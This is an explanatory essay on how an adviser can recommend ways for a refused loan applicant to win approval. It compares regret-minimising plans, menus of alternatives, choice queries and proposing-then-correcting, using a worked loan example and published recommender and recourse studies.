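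When no plan has zero regret, the lowest maximum regret limits how much asking could help. The mixed plan leaves every applicant within 3 of their best option. An interview that burdened them by more than 3 would therefore leave every kind of applicant worse off than if the adviser had recommended the mixed plan, even if the interview revealed exactly what they find burdensome. Tang and colleagues use the same quantity to measure the value of learning individual facts. In one of their tasks, a planner schedules rides for two vehicles, each with an early return time that the records omit. One of these times changes the best schedule, but the other has a regret of zero even though it sounds just as important, so asking about it would not improve the plan.

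Boutilier and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The system calculates the lowest maximum regret, asks a question, rules out the preferences that don't fit the answer, and repeats until the regret is acceptably low. In the loan example, asking whether the applicant is short of time lowers the regret from 3 to 0. Asking about budget or risk could leave a regret of 1.

Researchers tested the procedure on a car-rental problem with 150 unknown preference values. In the more successful strategies, the system asked only about features of the car it would currently recommend and of the rival that would cause the most regret. After 80 questions, the average worst-case loss fell from about 18% of the best achievable value to under 2%. Eighty questions is far too many for renting a car, as the researchers largely concede, but they consider it reasonable when the stakes are high. The users were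 simulated and answered every question accurately.

*Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2024) brings the combination to algorithmic recourse, with far fewer questions. It assumes that the cost of moving from the applicant's present data $x_0$ to new data $x$ is

$$C(x) = (x - x_0)^\top A\,(x - x_0),$$

where $A$ is a matrix of weights particular to that person. Its diagonal entries give the difficulty of each change, and the others capture whether two changes are harder or easier together than apart. The system shows the applicant two profiles that would win approval and asks which they would rather work towards. Each answer rules out the matrices under which the rejected profile would have been clearly cheaper. The system picks each pair so that the dividing line between the two answers passes close to the centre of the matrices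 still in play, which means that either answer should eliminate a good many.

After a fixed number of questions, usually five, many matrices still fit the answers. The hedged version of the method then looks for an approved profile that minimises

$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{U}} \,(x - x_0)^\top A\,(x - x_0),$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of matrices that remain. This is worst-case cost, not regret. If an applicant contradicts themselves, preferring one plan to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, there may be no matrix left. The paper's remedy is to let a set fraction of the answers be wrong, though it notes that the main commercial solvers can't handle the resulting problem.

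The tests used simulated applicants with randomly drawn matrices. Asking five questions reduced the average cost from 0.11 to 0.08 on a bank dataset and from 0.03 to 0.01 on German credit records, compared with a standard method that uses no questions and looks for a nearby approved profile. It made no difference on student records. In a version that recommends a sequence of steps, the reductions ranged from about 4% to 32%. Nguyen and colleagues also compared their method with PEAR, using ten questions each and a true cost function that matched neither method's assumptions. The cost of their plans was 16% lower than PEAR's on one dataset and about the same on the other.

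These results are better evidence for asking than for hedging, because in the comparison with PEAR the new method planned for the matrix at the centre of the remaining set and did not hedge. The paper also compares hedged plans with plans for the central matrix, but only on length, and finds the hedged ones longer (4.14 against 3.96 on the German data). The increase is small, but the comparison doesn't show how much hedging helps the applicants who need it.

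### When questions can't improve the worst case

A theorem in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, by Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), seems to make asking questions pointless for an adviser who cares only about the worst case. They were designing questions for officials who allocate scarce housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, and wanted to guarantee the best possible outcome whatever the officials' values turned out to be. They prove that no number of questions improves this guarantee if the set of available plans is convex, meaning that blending any two available plans in any proportion gives another available plan. The theorem also assumes that a plan's value is a weighted sum of its features, and that for any two possible users, anyone whose values lie between theirs is also a possible user.

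The loan example shows why this is true. If applicants could split their effort between overtime, spending cuts and refinancing however they liked, with each option's cost proportional to its share of the effort, a blend of 39% overtime, 39% spending cuts and 22% refinancing would cost about 4.94 under all three profiles. No blend has a lower worst case. But an applicant's costs might be a weighted average of the three profiles, with 38% from the one short of time, 34% from the one on a tight budget and 28% from the one averse to risk. Overtime, spending cuts, refinancing and every blend of them would cost this applicant about 4.94, so even an adviser who knew everything about them could do no better. Since any applicant might have these costs, asking questions can't bring the guaranteed cost below 4.94.

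Questions can still help nearly everybody else. An applicant who is only short of time would see their cost fall from 4.94 to 2. The theorem doesn't reflect such gains because it counts only the worst case. The same is true of cost-adaptive recourse. Before any questions, the worst cost matrix makes every direction of change as hard as the scale allows, and hedging against it means recommending the approved profile at the shortest straight-line distance. That distance is one of the crude measures of effort that the method was supposed to replace. An applicant who had that matrix would get the same plan after any number of honest answers, while others would get lower-cost plans.

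The conditions often fail in practice. Nobody can take out 22% of a refinancing deal, or get a third of a degree's benefit by finishing a third of it. When the plans are separate items like these, asking questions improves the guarantee. Vayanos and colleagues measured the improvement on randomly generated problems, on a scale from 0 for the best guarantee without questions to 1 for the guarantee with full knowledge. One well-chosen question reached 0.62 on average, ten questions each chosen in light of the earlier answers reached 0.91, and ten random questions reached 0.54. Questions also help if users come in a few distinct types with nobody in between. In the original loan table, asking about time lowers the worst-case cost from 5 to 3.

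The theorem doesn't carry over to minimax regret either, even when plans can be blended. The in-between applicant who set the limit on worst-case cost has no regret, because no better plan was available. People at the extremes have the largest regrets, and asking them a question would change the plan. An adviser that minimises the largest regret therefore still has a reason to ask when it can.

### What hedging gives up

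The mixed plan is no group's first choice. Someone short of time bears a cost of 5 under it, compared with 2 under spending cuts, and a critic could fairly say that it disappoints everybody equally. Defenders can answer that refinancing, the best guess, is no group's first choice either. A plan that is perfect for one group is useful only to an adviser who knows which group the user belongs to. An adviser who could show several plans would avoid this problem, and *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) extends maximum regret to whole menus by assuming that users pick the best plan on offer.

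The mixed plan also has a higher average cost, 5.00 against 4.75 for refinancing. Defenders see the extra 0.25 as an insurance premium that reduces maximum regret from 7 to 3, and an adviser who dislikes unequal outcomes would accept a larger difference. But no set of beliefs about the applicants would justify the mixed plan on average cost alone. Suppose the adviser drew lots, with a 39% chance each of recommending overtime or spending cuts and a 22% chance of recommending refinancing. By the same arithmetic as for the blend, the expected cost would be about 4.94 for every type of applicant, slightly less than for the mixed plan. So whatever shares the adviser believes in, at least one specialised plan has a lower expected cost than the mixed plan.

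The reply is that each applicant gets one plan, not an average of three. Under the lottery, someone short of time has a 39% chance of being told to work overtime, at a cost of 9, and may well give up. This argument seems right where bad plans fail outright or do lasting harm. Where a bad plan is merely annoying, it's hard to see why the adviser should accept the extra cost of a plan that suits many kinds of user.

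The most serious weakness is that the choice of plan depends on which profiles the adviser includes. If it left out the risk-averse applicants, refinancing would have a maximum regret of 1 and would easily be the best plan. Suppose it instead adds a profile for people for whom any single change has a cost of 2, but several at once are exhausting and have a cost of 10. The mixed plan's maximum regret then rises to 8, which takes it from the best plan to the worst. This happens even if only one applicant in a thousand fits the new profile, because the rule ignores how common each profile is.

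The list of plans also matters. Regret compares a plan with the best alternative, so adding an option that the adviser would never recommend can change which of the others it chooses. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this long-standing objection. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a limit on regret worked out for one set of options doesn't generally hold for another. If the applicant's employer stops offering overtime, the adviser has to redo the whole calculation. Defenders can fairly reply that the recommendation should depend on the options, because what a user loses by following a plan depends on what else they could have done.

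An obvious way to repair the choice of profiles is to protect most users instead of all of them. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) tries this for a different kind of uncertainty, about how changing one thing in an applicant's life affects the rest. With 20 candidate causal models, requiring a plan to work under every one can rule out every permitted action. The method found a plan in 38 cases when plans had to work only under models carrying 90% of the total weight, in 95 cases at 80%, and in 100 cases at 60%. A loan adviser could likewise ignore the rarest profiles, but the people it ignored would have no protection. It would also need to know which profiles are rare, and minimax regret was meant to work without that information.

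Hard limits are an even bigger problem for a mixed plan. Such a plan works only for people who can take every step in it, and the applicant with the medical bills can't cut spending at all. If the adviser includes that applicant's profile among those it considers, the mixed plan's maximum regret is infinite, while overtime and refinancing may remain possible. Combining several steps protects users against differences in how hard people find each step, but every added step is another that a user may be unable to take. Even an adviser that prefers mixed plans should therefore first ask what the user can't do.

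## The case for offering a few different plans

An adviser can list a few separate plans and let the applicant pick one, instead of combining several steps in one plan. The list then has to include, for each applicant, at least one plan that suits them, but no single plan has to be tolerable to everybody.

Yadav and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. They assume that a user who sees several plans will choose the one that is cheapest for them, so the cost of a menu to that user is the cost of its cheapest plan. The adviser doesn't know the user's cost function, so it draws $M$ plausible ones, $C_1, \dots, C_M$, and takes the average. The result is the *expected minimum cost* of a menu $S$:

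$$\mathrm{EMC}(S) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \min_{I \in S} C_i(I).$$

The loan example has only three cost profiles, so the adviser can weight each by its probability instead of drawing samples. The table gives the cost of the cheaper plan in every pair.

| Menu | Short of time (0.40) | Tight budget (0.35) | Averse to risk (0.25) | Expected minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime, spending cuts | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 |
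| Overtime, refinancing | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.65 |
| Spending cuts, refinancing | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.85 |
| Overtime, a little of each | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.45 |
| Refinancing, a little of each | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.50 |
| Spending cuts, a little of each | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.55 |

The best pair is overtime and spending cuts. Its expected minimum cost is 2.25, less than half the 4.75 of refinancing alone. Overtime is the worst of the four single plans because it has a cost of 9 for people short of time. But those people would pick spending cuts from the menu, so their dislike of overtime no longer matters. Refinancing and spending cuts are the two best single plans, but as a pair they have a higher expected minimum cost of 2.85. The mixed plan, which was the safest choice when the adviser could offer only one, appears in the three worst pairs.

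With the best pair, every applicant can choose the plan that has the lowest cost for them out of all four. Nobody has any regret or bears a cost above 3, so the applicants who would have abandoned a plan with a cost above 6 now finish. A menu also makes hard limits easier to handle, because its expected cost stays finite as long as everyone can carry out at least one plan on it. If the risk-averse applicants couldn't cut their spending at all, the best pair would still have a cost of 2.25, because those applicants would have chosen overtime anyway.

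### Why the best items make a poor list

Many recommender systems score each item separately and show the highest-scoring ones. Price and Messinger (2005), in *Optimal Recommendation Sets*, argued for choosing the whole list together. They proved that finding the best list is NP-complete, which means that exact methods can become too slow to use as the number of items grows. But they also found two fast approximations that came very close to the best list on real and synthetic data, and did better than showing the individually best items.

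Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, illustrate the difference with four laptops, an example taken from Price and Messinger. Half of the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are travelling executives who care only about battery life. One laptop has excellent speed and terrible battery life, another is the reverse, and two are middling on both. Each middling laptop has an expected value of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.525 for each extreme one. A shop that showed both middling laptops would give customers an average value of only 0.60, because the two are so similar. If it showed both extreme laptops, every customer would find a perfect one, and the average would be 1.

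### Building a menu when costs are unknown

A real adviser has no table of profiles, so Yadav and colleagues generate them. For each imaginary user, their procedure picks a random subset of the features that people can change and treats the rest as impossible for that user to change. It then divides one unit of willingness at random among the chosen features. A feature with a larger share is easier for that user to change.

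The size of a change matters too, and the researchers combine two ways of measuring it. One counts steps, so going from a high-school diploma to a master's degree takes two steps. The other uses population percentiles, as Ustun and colleagues did. The procedure gives each imaginary user a random mixture of the two measures, then scales it down for the features that user is more willing to change. A real user can replace the random draws by naming the features they could change or by giving their own willingness scores.

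The adviser then needs a menu that does well across these imaginary users. The search algorithm, *Cost-Optimized Local Search* (COLS), starts with a set of plans and makes a variant of each by changing two features. It checks which variants the scoring model would approve and what each would cost every imaginary user. COLS replaces a plan on the menu with a variant only when the swap lowers the expected minimum cost, so that cost never rises from one round to the next. A parallel version runs several searches from different starting points and keeps the best menu.

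Yadav and colleagues tested the method on US census records, where a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and on criminal records from Florida, where a model predicted whether a bail applicant would reoffend. Every method could query the model 5,000 times per user and offer ten plans. They gave each simulated user a hidden cost function and counted the user as satisfied if the lowest-cost plan had a cost below 1, the cost of the hardest possible change to a single feature. On the census data, the parallel version of the method satisfied 75.8% of users, compared with 49.9% for the best competing method, by Ustun and colleagues. On the criminal records, the figures were 83.7% and 65.8%.

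Most of that gain came from giving more users a plan within their hard limits, and less from making the workable plans easier. On the census data, 79.2% of users got at least one plan that they could carry out, compared with 56.9% under the rival method. Among users who got a workable plan, about 96% were satisfied under the new method and 88% under the rival. The rival was at some disadvantage, because Ustun and colleagues designed it for linear models and the model here was a neural network.

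The same procedure generated the costs of both the simulated and the imaginary users, which favours any method. The researchers therefore also built menus for users who measured changes only in steps and tested them on users who measured changes only in percentiles, and the reverse. About as many users were satisfied as before. This suggests that the method can tolerate a wrong assumption about how users measure changes, but the test did not cover wrong assumptions about their limits and willingness scores, which both groups still received in the same way.

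In a small study, three computer science undergraduates played 100 synthetic users from the census data. They saw each user's circumstances and willingness scores, and compared recommendations from COLS and the rival method without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred COLS for 57% of the users and the rival for 25%, with no preference for the rest. They also judged 60% of the COLS recommendations reasonable, against 33% of the rival's. The students agreed with one another fairly closely. But they worked from written preferences, which real applicants don't have, so the study tests whether the plans fit a description of a user.

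### Plans that differ in cost, not just in content

Earlier recourse methods also offered several plans, designed to change different features of the applicant. The reasoning was that someone who can't make one change might manage another. This approach requires no model of anyone's costs, which is an advantage when the adviser knows nothing about them.

Features are a poor guide to who will like a plan. In the loan example, overtime changes income, spending cuts change expenses and refinancing changes debt. No two of these plans change the same feature, so a measure of feature diversity rates every pair as equally diverse, even though the pairs' expected minimum costs range from 2.25 to 2.85. Plans that look the same to the bank can also differ greatly for the applicant. A parent who can't work weekday evenings might be able to work on Saturdays, but the bank would record the same rise in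 income either way.

Yadav and colleagues ran the same simple search with different goals to see how much the goal mattered. The search satisfied 49.8% of users when the goal was to lower the expected minimum cost, and none when it was to make the plans' features as different as possible. COLS, which used a better search to lower the expected minimum cost, satisfied 68.8%. Its menus had about half the feature diversity of the menus that satisfied nobody.

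That comparison makes feature diversity look worse than it should. The easiest way to make plans differ is to have each one change many features, and the diverse plans changed about 64% of a user's features on average, compared with about 26% for COLS. A plan with that many steps is likely to include one the user can't take. Practical methods also try to keep plans close to the applicant's present situation, but one of them, DICE, satisfied only 2.5% of users in the main census experiment. The evidence supports choosing plans that are each easy for different people, and it gives little reason to expect that varying the features alone will achieve this.

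### The best menu is also the best question

The adviser also learns about a user's costs from which plan they choose, and this is how PEAR learns. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, for a single round, the best menu of a given size is also the best choice query of that size, so the adviser doesn't have to trade off offering good plans against learning about the user's costs in that round.

They state the result in terms of benefit to the user, but it works in the same way for costs. As a menu, a set of plans $S$ has the expected minimum cost defined above. As a choice query, it has a different value, because the adviser doesn't have to give the user the plan they picked. It updates its beliefs and recommends the best plan of all, whether or not that plan was on the menu. The expected cost after the answer is

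$$\mathrm{Q}(S) = \sum_{I \in S} P(I)\, \min_J \mathbb{E}\,[\,C(J) \mid \text{the user picks } I\,],$$

where $P(I)$ is the probability that the user picks plan $I$, and $J$ ranges over every plan available. $\mathrm{Q}(S)$ can't be higher than $\mathrm{EMC}(S)$, because the adviser could always recommend exactly what the user picked.

The proof relies on converting any question into a menu that is at least as good. Suppose the adviser asks the applicant to choose between refinancing and the mixed plan. Those who pick refinancing must be short of time or on a tight budget, and refinancing is the best plan for that group as a whole, at a cost of 3. Those who pick the mixed plan must be averse to risk, so the adviser should recommend overtime, also at a cost of 3. The pair therefore has an expected cost of 3.00 as a question, compared with 3.50 as a menu.

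Now the adviser offers a new menu of its two recommendations, refinancing and overtime. Every applicant can pick the plan the adviser would have recommended to them, so nobody is worse off than if the adviser had asked the question. Applicants on a tight budget are better off, because the adviser would have recommended refinancing, at a cost of 3, and they can now choose overtime, at a cost of 2. The new menu has an expected minimum cost of 2.65.

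The same step works for any question, so if some question led to a lower expected cost than the best menu, the adviser could turn it into a menu better than the best one, which is impossible. The best menu does at least as well when the adviser uses it as a question, so no other question of the same size can beat it.

Viappiani and Boutilier also use the step as an algorithm, which they call *query iteration*. Starting from refinancing and overtime, it gives spending cuts and overtime, which is the best pair, and applying it again changes nothing. The procedure can get stuck on a menu that isn't the best, so the starting point matters, but it is fast. On a database of 187 rental flats, an exhaustive search took 1,815 seconds to find the best question and 405 seconds to find the best menu, while query iteration took 0.15 seconds. With 506 items, the exhaustive searches would have needed two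 weeks for the question and two days for the menu, while query iteration took 0.05 seconds.

PEAR relies on this theorem when it builds its choice queries, although it adds plans one at a time. In the loan example, that method would start with refinancing, the best single plan, then add overtime and stop at 2.65. It would miss the best pair, which doesn't include refinancing. Viappiani and Boutilier show that if users choose without error, adding items one at a time achieves at least 75% of the best possible value for a pair and at least 63% for a menu of any size.

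The theorem also means that the adviser can limit its questions to plans the applicant could really adopt, since the best question never needs to contain an imaginary one. The applicant can then stop as soon as they see a plan they like. An adviser that asked its questions first and recommended plans later would have to decide when to switch, and might lose an impatient applicant before recommending anything.

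However, the result concerns only one round and compares menus only with other menus of the same size. It doesn't cover asking the applicant directly what they can't do, which might be worth more than offering any pair of plans. The theorem also doesn't work in reverse. Offering refinancing and overtime is as informative as offering the best pair, since both pairs separate people who are short of time from everyone else, but it is a worse menu.

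### The version without probabilities

An adviser that doesn't trust its estimates of how common each profile is can also use minimax regret to choose a menu, counting only the plan on the menu that is best for each user. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the menu with the smallest maximum regret is also the best question by this measure, because no other choice query of that size guarantees a lower maximum regret after the user answers.

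In the loan example, the safest single plan has a maximum regret of 3 and the best pair has a maximum regret of 0. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with five items whose value to the user depends on one unknown number. The best single item has a maximum regret of 0.5, and the best pair has a maximum regret of 0.07. That pair doesn't include the best single item, and any pair that does has a maximum regret of at least 0.45. An adviser that starts with its safest plan and then adds an alternative may therefore offer a much riskier pair than one that chooses both plans together.

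They also ran simulations in which users repeatedly picked their favourite from a few student rentals. When the system chose each menu of three as a whole, it needed about 35 rounds to guarantee that it had found the best flat. For the first 35 rounds, showing the three flats that were individually safest did no better than showing random flats. Choosing menus of five as a whole reduced the number of rounds needed to about 20, but users would still have looked at about 100 listings, roughly as many as with menus of three. The system was recommending the best flat before it could guarantee that it was the best, after about 25 rounds with menus of three and 10 with menus of five.

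### When users pick the wrong plan

So far the applicants have always recognised their cheapest plan. If each of them instead picks the wrong plan with probability $\beta$, the expected cost of the best pair in the loan example is

$$2.25 + 5.5\,\beta,$$

because a wrong choice adds 7 for people who are short of time or on a tight budget and 1 for people averse to risk. With one wrong choice in ten, the cost is 2.80. The menu remains better than refinancing alone until users are wrong about 45% of the time. Applicants who chose at random would bear an average cost of 5.00, and the adviser would have done better to recommend refinancing to everyone.

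Viappiani and Boutilier study two models of error. In the first, each inferior option has the same small chance of being the one the user picks. Their theorem still holds under this model, except that the best menu may contain fewer plans than the maximum allowed. In the second, which PEAR uses, people confuse two plans more often when the costs are close. The best menu is then either the best question or close to it. For a pair of plans, the gap is at most about $0.28/\lambda$, where a larger $\lambda$ again means more consistent choices.

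The gap is small because errors are frequent only when they do little harm. With $\lambda = 1$, the only common mistake is that risk-averse applicants choose spending cuts, which loses them just 1. Altogether, errors raise the expected cost of the best pair from 2.25 to about 2.32.

Errors do change the effect of adding more plans. Another option can't hurt someone who always chooses correctly, but anyone else might pick it by mistake. If the adviser adds refinancing to the best pair, the expected minimum cost for a perfect chooser stays at 2.25, because no user prefers refinancing. But with $\lambda = 1$ the expected cost rises from about 2.32 to 2.52, since people who are short of time or on a tight budget now sometimes choose refinancing. The upper limit on the loss from errors also grows, from $0.28/\lambda$ for two plans to about $1.10/\lambda$ for ten. In one simulation with rental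 flats and error-prone users, the best menus had about eight options, and menus gradually got worse as more were added.

Both models assume that people are always at least as likely to choose a better plan as a worse one. That assumption fails for someone who systematically underestimates how exhausting overtime will be. If someone short of time puts the cost of overtime at 1 when it is really 9, they will confidently choose it. A knowledgeable adviser could protect them from that mistake by proposing a single plan, but a menu can't. The case for menus is therefore strongest when people know their own circumstances better than the adviser does and can picture what each plan would involve.

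### Do more options put people off?

Expected minimum cost also assumes that reading and comparing plans takes no effort. Psychological research suggests that long lists can be so unpleasant that people choose badly or don't choose at all. Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 6 or 24 jams. More shoppers came to the table when it had 24 jams, but only 3% of them bought one, compared with 30% of those who came when it had six. In another of their experiments, people who chose from 30 chocolates rated their satisfaction with their choice 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people who chose from six. Only 12% of them accepted a box of chocolates instead of money as payment for taking part, compared with 48% of those who chose from six.

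Later studies often failed to find the same effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger choice was 0.02 standard deviations, almost exactly zero. One of the experiments repeated the jam study with 504 shoppers in Germany and found no harm from the larger display. Published experiments were more likely than unpublished ones to report that too much choice was harmful, and newer experiments were less likely to do so.

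The number of options can still matter even though the average effect was zero. Results varied between experiments by more than chance would easily explain, partly depending on who was choosing. People who had expertise or clear preferences did better with more options. In experiments by Chernev, for example, people with clear preferences about chocolates benefited from having 16 instead of four, while others did worse with 16. Few people have had any reason to form preferences about ways of reversing a loan refusal, so a long menu from a loan adviser may harm those who most need help working out what they want.

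But most of these experiments offered far more options than any adviser would need, with an average of seven in the small sets and 34 in the large ones. Only three of the comparisons set three options against ten or twelve, which is closer to the choice an adviser faces. In one, with 69 participants, people did noticeably worse with ten. In the other two, with 340 participants between them, people did slightly better with twelve. So the experiments give no reason to think that two or three plans are too many, and they do not settle whether ten are too many.

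Scheibehenne and colleagues also review explanations for choice overload, one of which supports offering cost-diverse menus. As a set of attractive options grows, the options tend to become more alike, which makes choosing harder and the second-best option more tempting. Plans chosen to suit different people differ more in how costly any one user finds them. Someone on a tight budget can easily choose between overtime at a cost of 2 and spending cuts at a cost of 9, but would find it difficult to choose among five slightly different overtime schedules.

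The experiments are limited evidence about plans. They mostly measured whether people chose anything and how satisfied they were, but a satisfied person may still have overlooked an option that would have suited them better. Most also involved cheap, simple goods. Reading a jam label takes seconds, while comparing two ways of restructuring debts could take an evening, and a wrong choice would matter far more.

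### How many plans to offer

The simplest way to account for reading is to measure its burden on the same scale as the plans' costs, and add a plan only if it lowers the expected minimum cost by more than that burden. In the loan example, going from refinancing alone to the best pair lowers the expected minimum cost by 2.50, so the adviser should offer two plans unless the burden of considering the second is greater than that. A third plan would not lower it further. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, for users who choose without error, a plan adds less to a menu than it would to a shorter menu containing only some of the same plans. The adviser can therefore stop once no remaining plan is worth the reading. Yadav and colleagues likewise found that three plans provided most of the benefit of ten.

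Such calculations favor short menus partly because they leave out the kinds of user the adviser hasn't thought of. The applicant with medical bills can't cut spending, and someone who has recently fallen seriously ill may not be able to work overtime either, in which case neither plan in the best pair would help. Refinancing might, although offering it doesn't benefit users who fit the three profiles the adviser considered, and it slightly raises their expected cost if they sometimes choose badly. An adviser that doubts its list of profiles therefore has a reason to offer a third plan that seems redundant. This is also the best argument for some diversity of features, since a plan with completely different steps is more likely to be possible for someone the adviser failed to imagine.

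A longer menu only reduces this problem, because the adviser can't include a plan for every situation it hasn't foreseen. If no plan suits the applicant and they have to choose anyway, their choice will also mislead the adviser. Someone who can't manage either of two plans, but picks overtime as the closer to workable, will seem to have time to spare. The adviser should at least let people reject all the plans, and ask them why.

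## The case for proposing first and letting the user correct

An adviser that lets people reject its plans and say why can propose one plan and change it if the user objects, rather than begin with a menu of options. Supporters of this policy argue that people often find out what they mind only when they see a concrete plan. They add that only people whose plan is wrong have to spend time correcting it, whereas everyone has to spend time answering a question.

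We can check the point about time in the loan example. Suppose that each exchange with the applicant, whether a question and its answer or an objection and a new plan, adds a burden of $q$ on the same scale as the plans. The adviser proposes refinancing. People who are short of time or on a tight budget accept it without objecting, at a burden of 3. The risk-averse quarter object that the interest rate might rise, so the adviser proposes overtime, which also has a burden of 3 for them. The expected total is $3.0 + 0.25q$. If the adviser instead asks everyone whether they are short of time, the average burden of the plans falls to 2.25, but everyone has to answer, so the total is $2.25 + q$. Proposing refinancing first is therefore better when $q$ is above 1.

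Asking is better below that point because most of the people who accepted refinancing without comment had a slightly better plan available, and the adviser never found out. But the adviser could start with a plan other than refinancing.

| First step | Who objects | Second proposal | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose refinancing | Averse to risk (25%) | Overtime | 3.00 + 0.25*q* |
| Propose spending cuts | Tight budget (35%) | Overtime | 2.50 + 0.35*q* |
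| Propose overtime | Short of time (40%) | Spending cuts | 2.25 + 0.40*q* |
| Ask about time | Nobody | None | 2.25 + *q* |

Overtime was the worst of the four plans for an adviser with only one chance. As a first draft, it beats asking however small $q$ is, and it beats refinancing as long as $q$ is below 5. Proposing overtime separates the applicants exactly as the question about time does, but the 60% who would have answered "no" don't have to reply. So an adviser that expects corrections should favour a plan that is either right or obviously wrong over one that most people can tolerate. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) formalises the choice between asking and being corrected for language-model assistants.

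### Knowing it when you see it

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could state a preference straight away or first ask for examples or a technical explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they asked for an explanation. We can't tell from the study whether the examples revealed a preference or created one.

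People may also find it easier to say what would be a burden to them than to describe their taste in knitwear. They usually know whether their evenings are free. But they are less likely to have considered how they would feel about a loan payment that could rise next spring, and seeing one in a plan gives them a reason to think about it.

An abstract question can also draw a misleading answer from an honest user. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes a student who wants unfurnished housing and doesn't care whether it is a room, a studio or an apartment. If the system asks which of the three she prefers, she may say "apartment" because she guesses that apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The system then steers her away from an unfurnished studio that would have suited her better.

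The evidence from finished work is weaker. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of a language model. The ordinary version nearly always wrote one draft and revised it in the researchers' simulations. The second was instructed to help users discover what they wanted, and the third was trained in when to offer options and when to revise. Of the people who used the ordinary version, 80% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 72% for the instructed version and 84% for the trained one, but these gaps amount to only a few people. The users' comments are more useful. Those who had the instructed version liked its options but felt that it "wasted time" before starting.

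### Critiquing

Recommender researchers call this kind of correction *critiquing*. The system shows an example, the user gives a reply such as "like this, but cheaper", and the system uses the reply to find another example. A loan applicant might say "like this, but less time". Chen and Pu (2010), in *Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems*, trace the idea to RABBIT, a 1982 system that helped people search databases.

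The weakness of critiquing is that people criticise only what the examples bring to mind. Viappiani and colleagues describe a shopper who wants a cheap laptop with a long battery life. The best matches all weigh about three kilograms, so the shopper never thinks to mention weight. Their remedy is to add *suggestions*, which are options, such as a light laptop, that would become the best choice if the user had one more preference than they had stated.

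They tested this on students looking for housing in real listings. Among 63 people who used the tool online, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial list, compared with 0.64 for those who didn't, although both groups went through about three rounds. In a supervised study, 40 students used the tool both with and without suggestions, then read through all 100 listings to decide which place they liked best. Among those who began without suggestions, 45% had found that place on their first try, and 80% had after switching to the version with suggestions. A second attempt doesn't by itself explain the improvement, because students who began with suggestions went from 72% to 67% when they switched to the version without them.

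Both versions relied on critiquing, so the study doesn't compare it with asking first. The 45% is worrying if corrections are supposed to lead users to the best plan, because more than half of those students had finished correcting the tool and settled on a place that wasn't their favourite. People stop objecting when a plan seems good enough, as most applicants do with refinancing.

Corrections can also take many rounds. Chen and Pu cite a live trial in which users needed 29 rounds on average when they changed one feature at a time, and 6 when they picked ready-made critiques that changed several at once, such as a cheaper camera from another maker with a lower resolution. But in Chen and Pu's user study in *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents*, people chose more accurately and with less mental effort when they made their own critiques. The loan example needs only one correction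 because it has only three kinds of applicant. An adviser that needed six corrections would lose most of its advantage over asking one good question.

### Correcting a recourse plan

Two studies have tried this approach with people who imagined they had been refused a loan. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that starts with five plans, each of which would get the loan approved. Users can then rate a change from very easy to impossible, set the range they would accept, limit the number of changes and generate new plans.

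Of the 41 participants, 33 settled on plans that reflected preferences they had entered, and 8 chose from the initial plans. Participants typically went through three batches, or about 15 plans, and took less than nine minutes on average. One rejected a plan to earn more, saying, "My income is fixed." Preferences differed sharply. Among those behind the chosen plans, the size of the loan was marked "very easy" to change in six cases and "impossible" in nine, so no shared cost function could have suited everyone.

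Users needed practice to correct the tool. Among people who set an acceptable range, 88% immediately changed it again, and the researchers suspect that users needed a few tries to understand the controls. All 41 participants had passed a short quiz on using the tool, which another nine recruits failed. Seven participants reported baffling suggestions, such as asking for $13 more to get approved. One person rejected that plan because it looked like a bug, so an adviser that treats every rejection as information about effort will sometimes draw the wrong conclusion.

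*Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of taking corrections. In the guided version, the system proposed one plan, the user rated it and said how achievable each change was, and the system learned from the ratings before proposing another. The exploratory version, modelled on GAM Coach, offered one or more plans and let users edit any feature, but did not learn from the edits. Twelve participants each played an invented applicant in both versions. None of the differences in their ratings was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people. Some commented that the guided version was quicker and the exploratory one more exciting. Participants valued the freedom to change anything, though none of them used it in elaborate ways.

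### When a correction comes too late

The case for proposing first depends on a draft taking almost no effort to produce. Software can usually produce one that easily, but a solicitor who could spend a week drafting the wrong contract should ask first.

The user also has to object before the plan does any harm. Suppose people who are short of time accept the overtime plan, start working extra shifts, and object only after bearing a burden of $d$. The expected total becomes $2.25 + 0.40(q + d)$, so proposing first is worse than asking if $d$ is more than $1.5q$. If $q$ is 1, working a sixth of the overtime cancels the advantage. Some plans can't be corrected once they have begun. Susan, a patient Mulley and colleagues describe, learned about hormone therapy only after her mastectomy.

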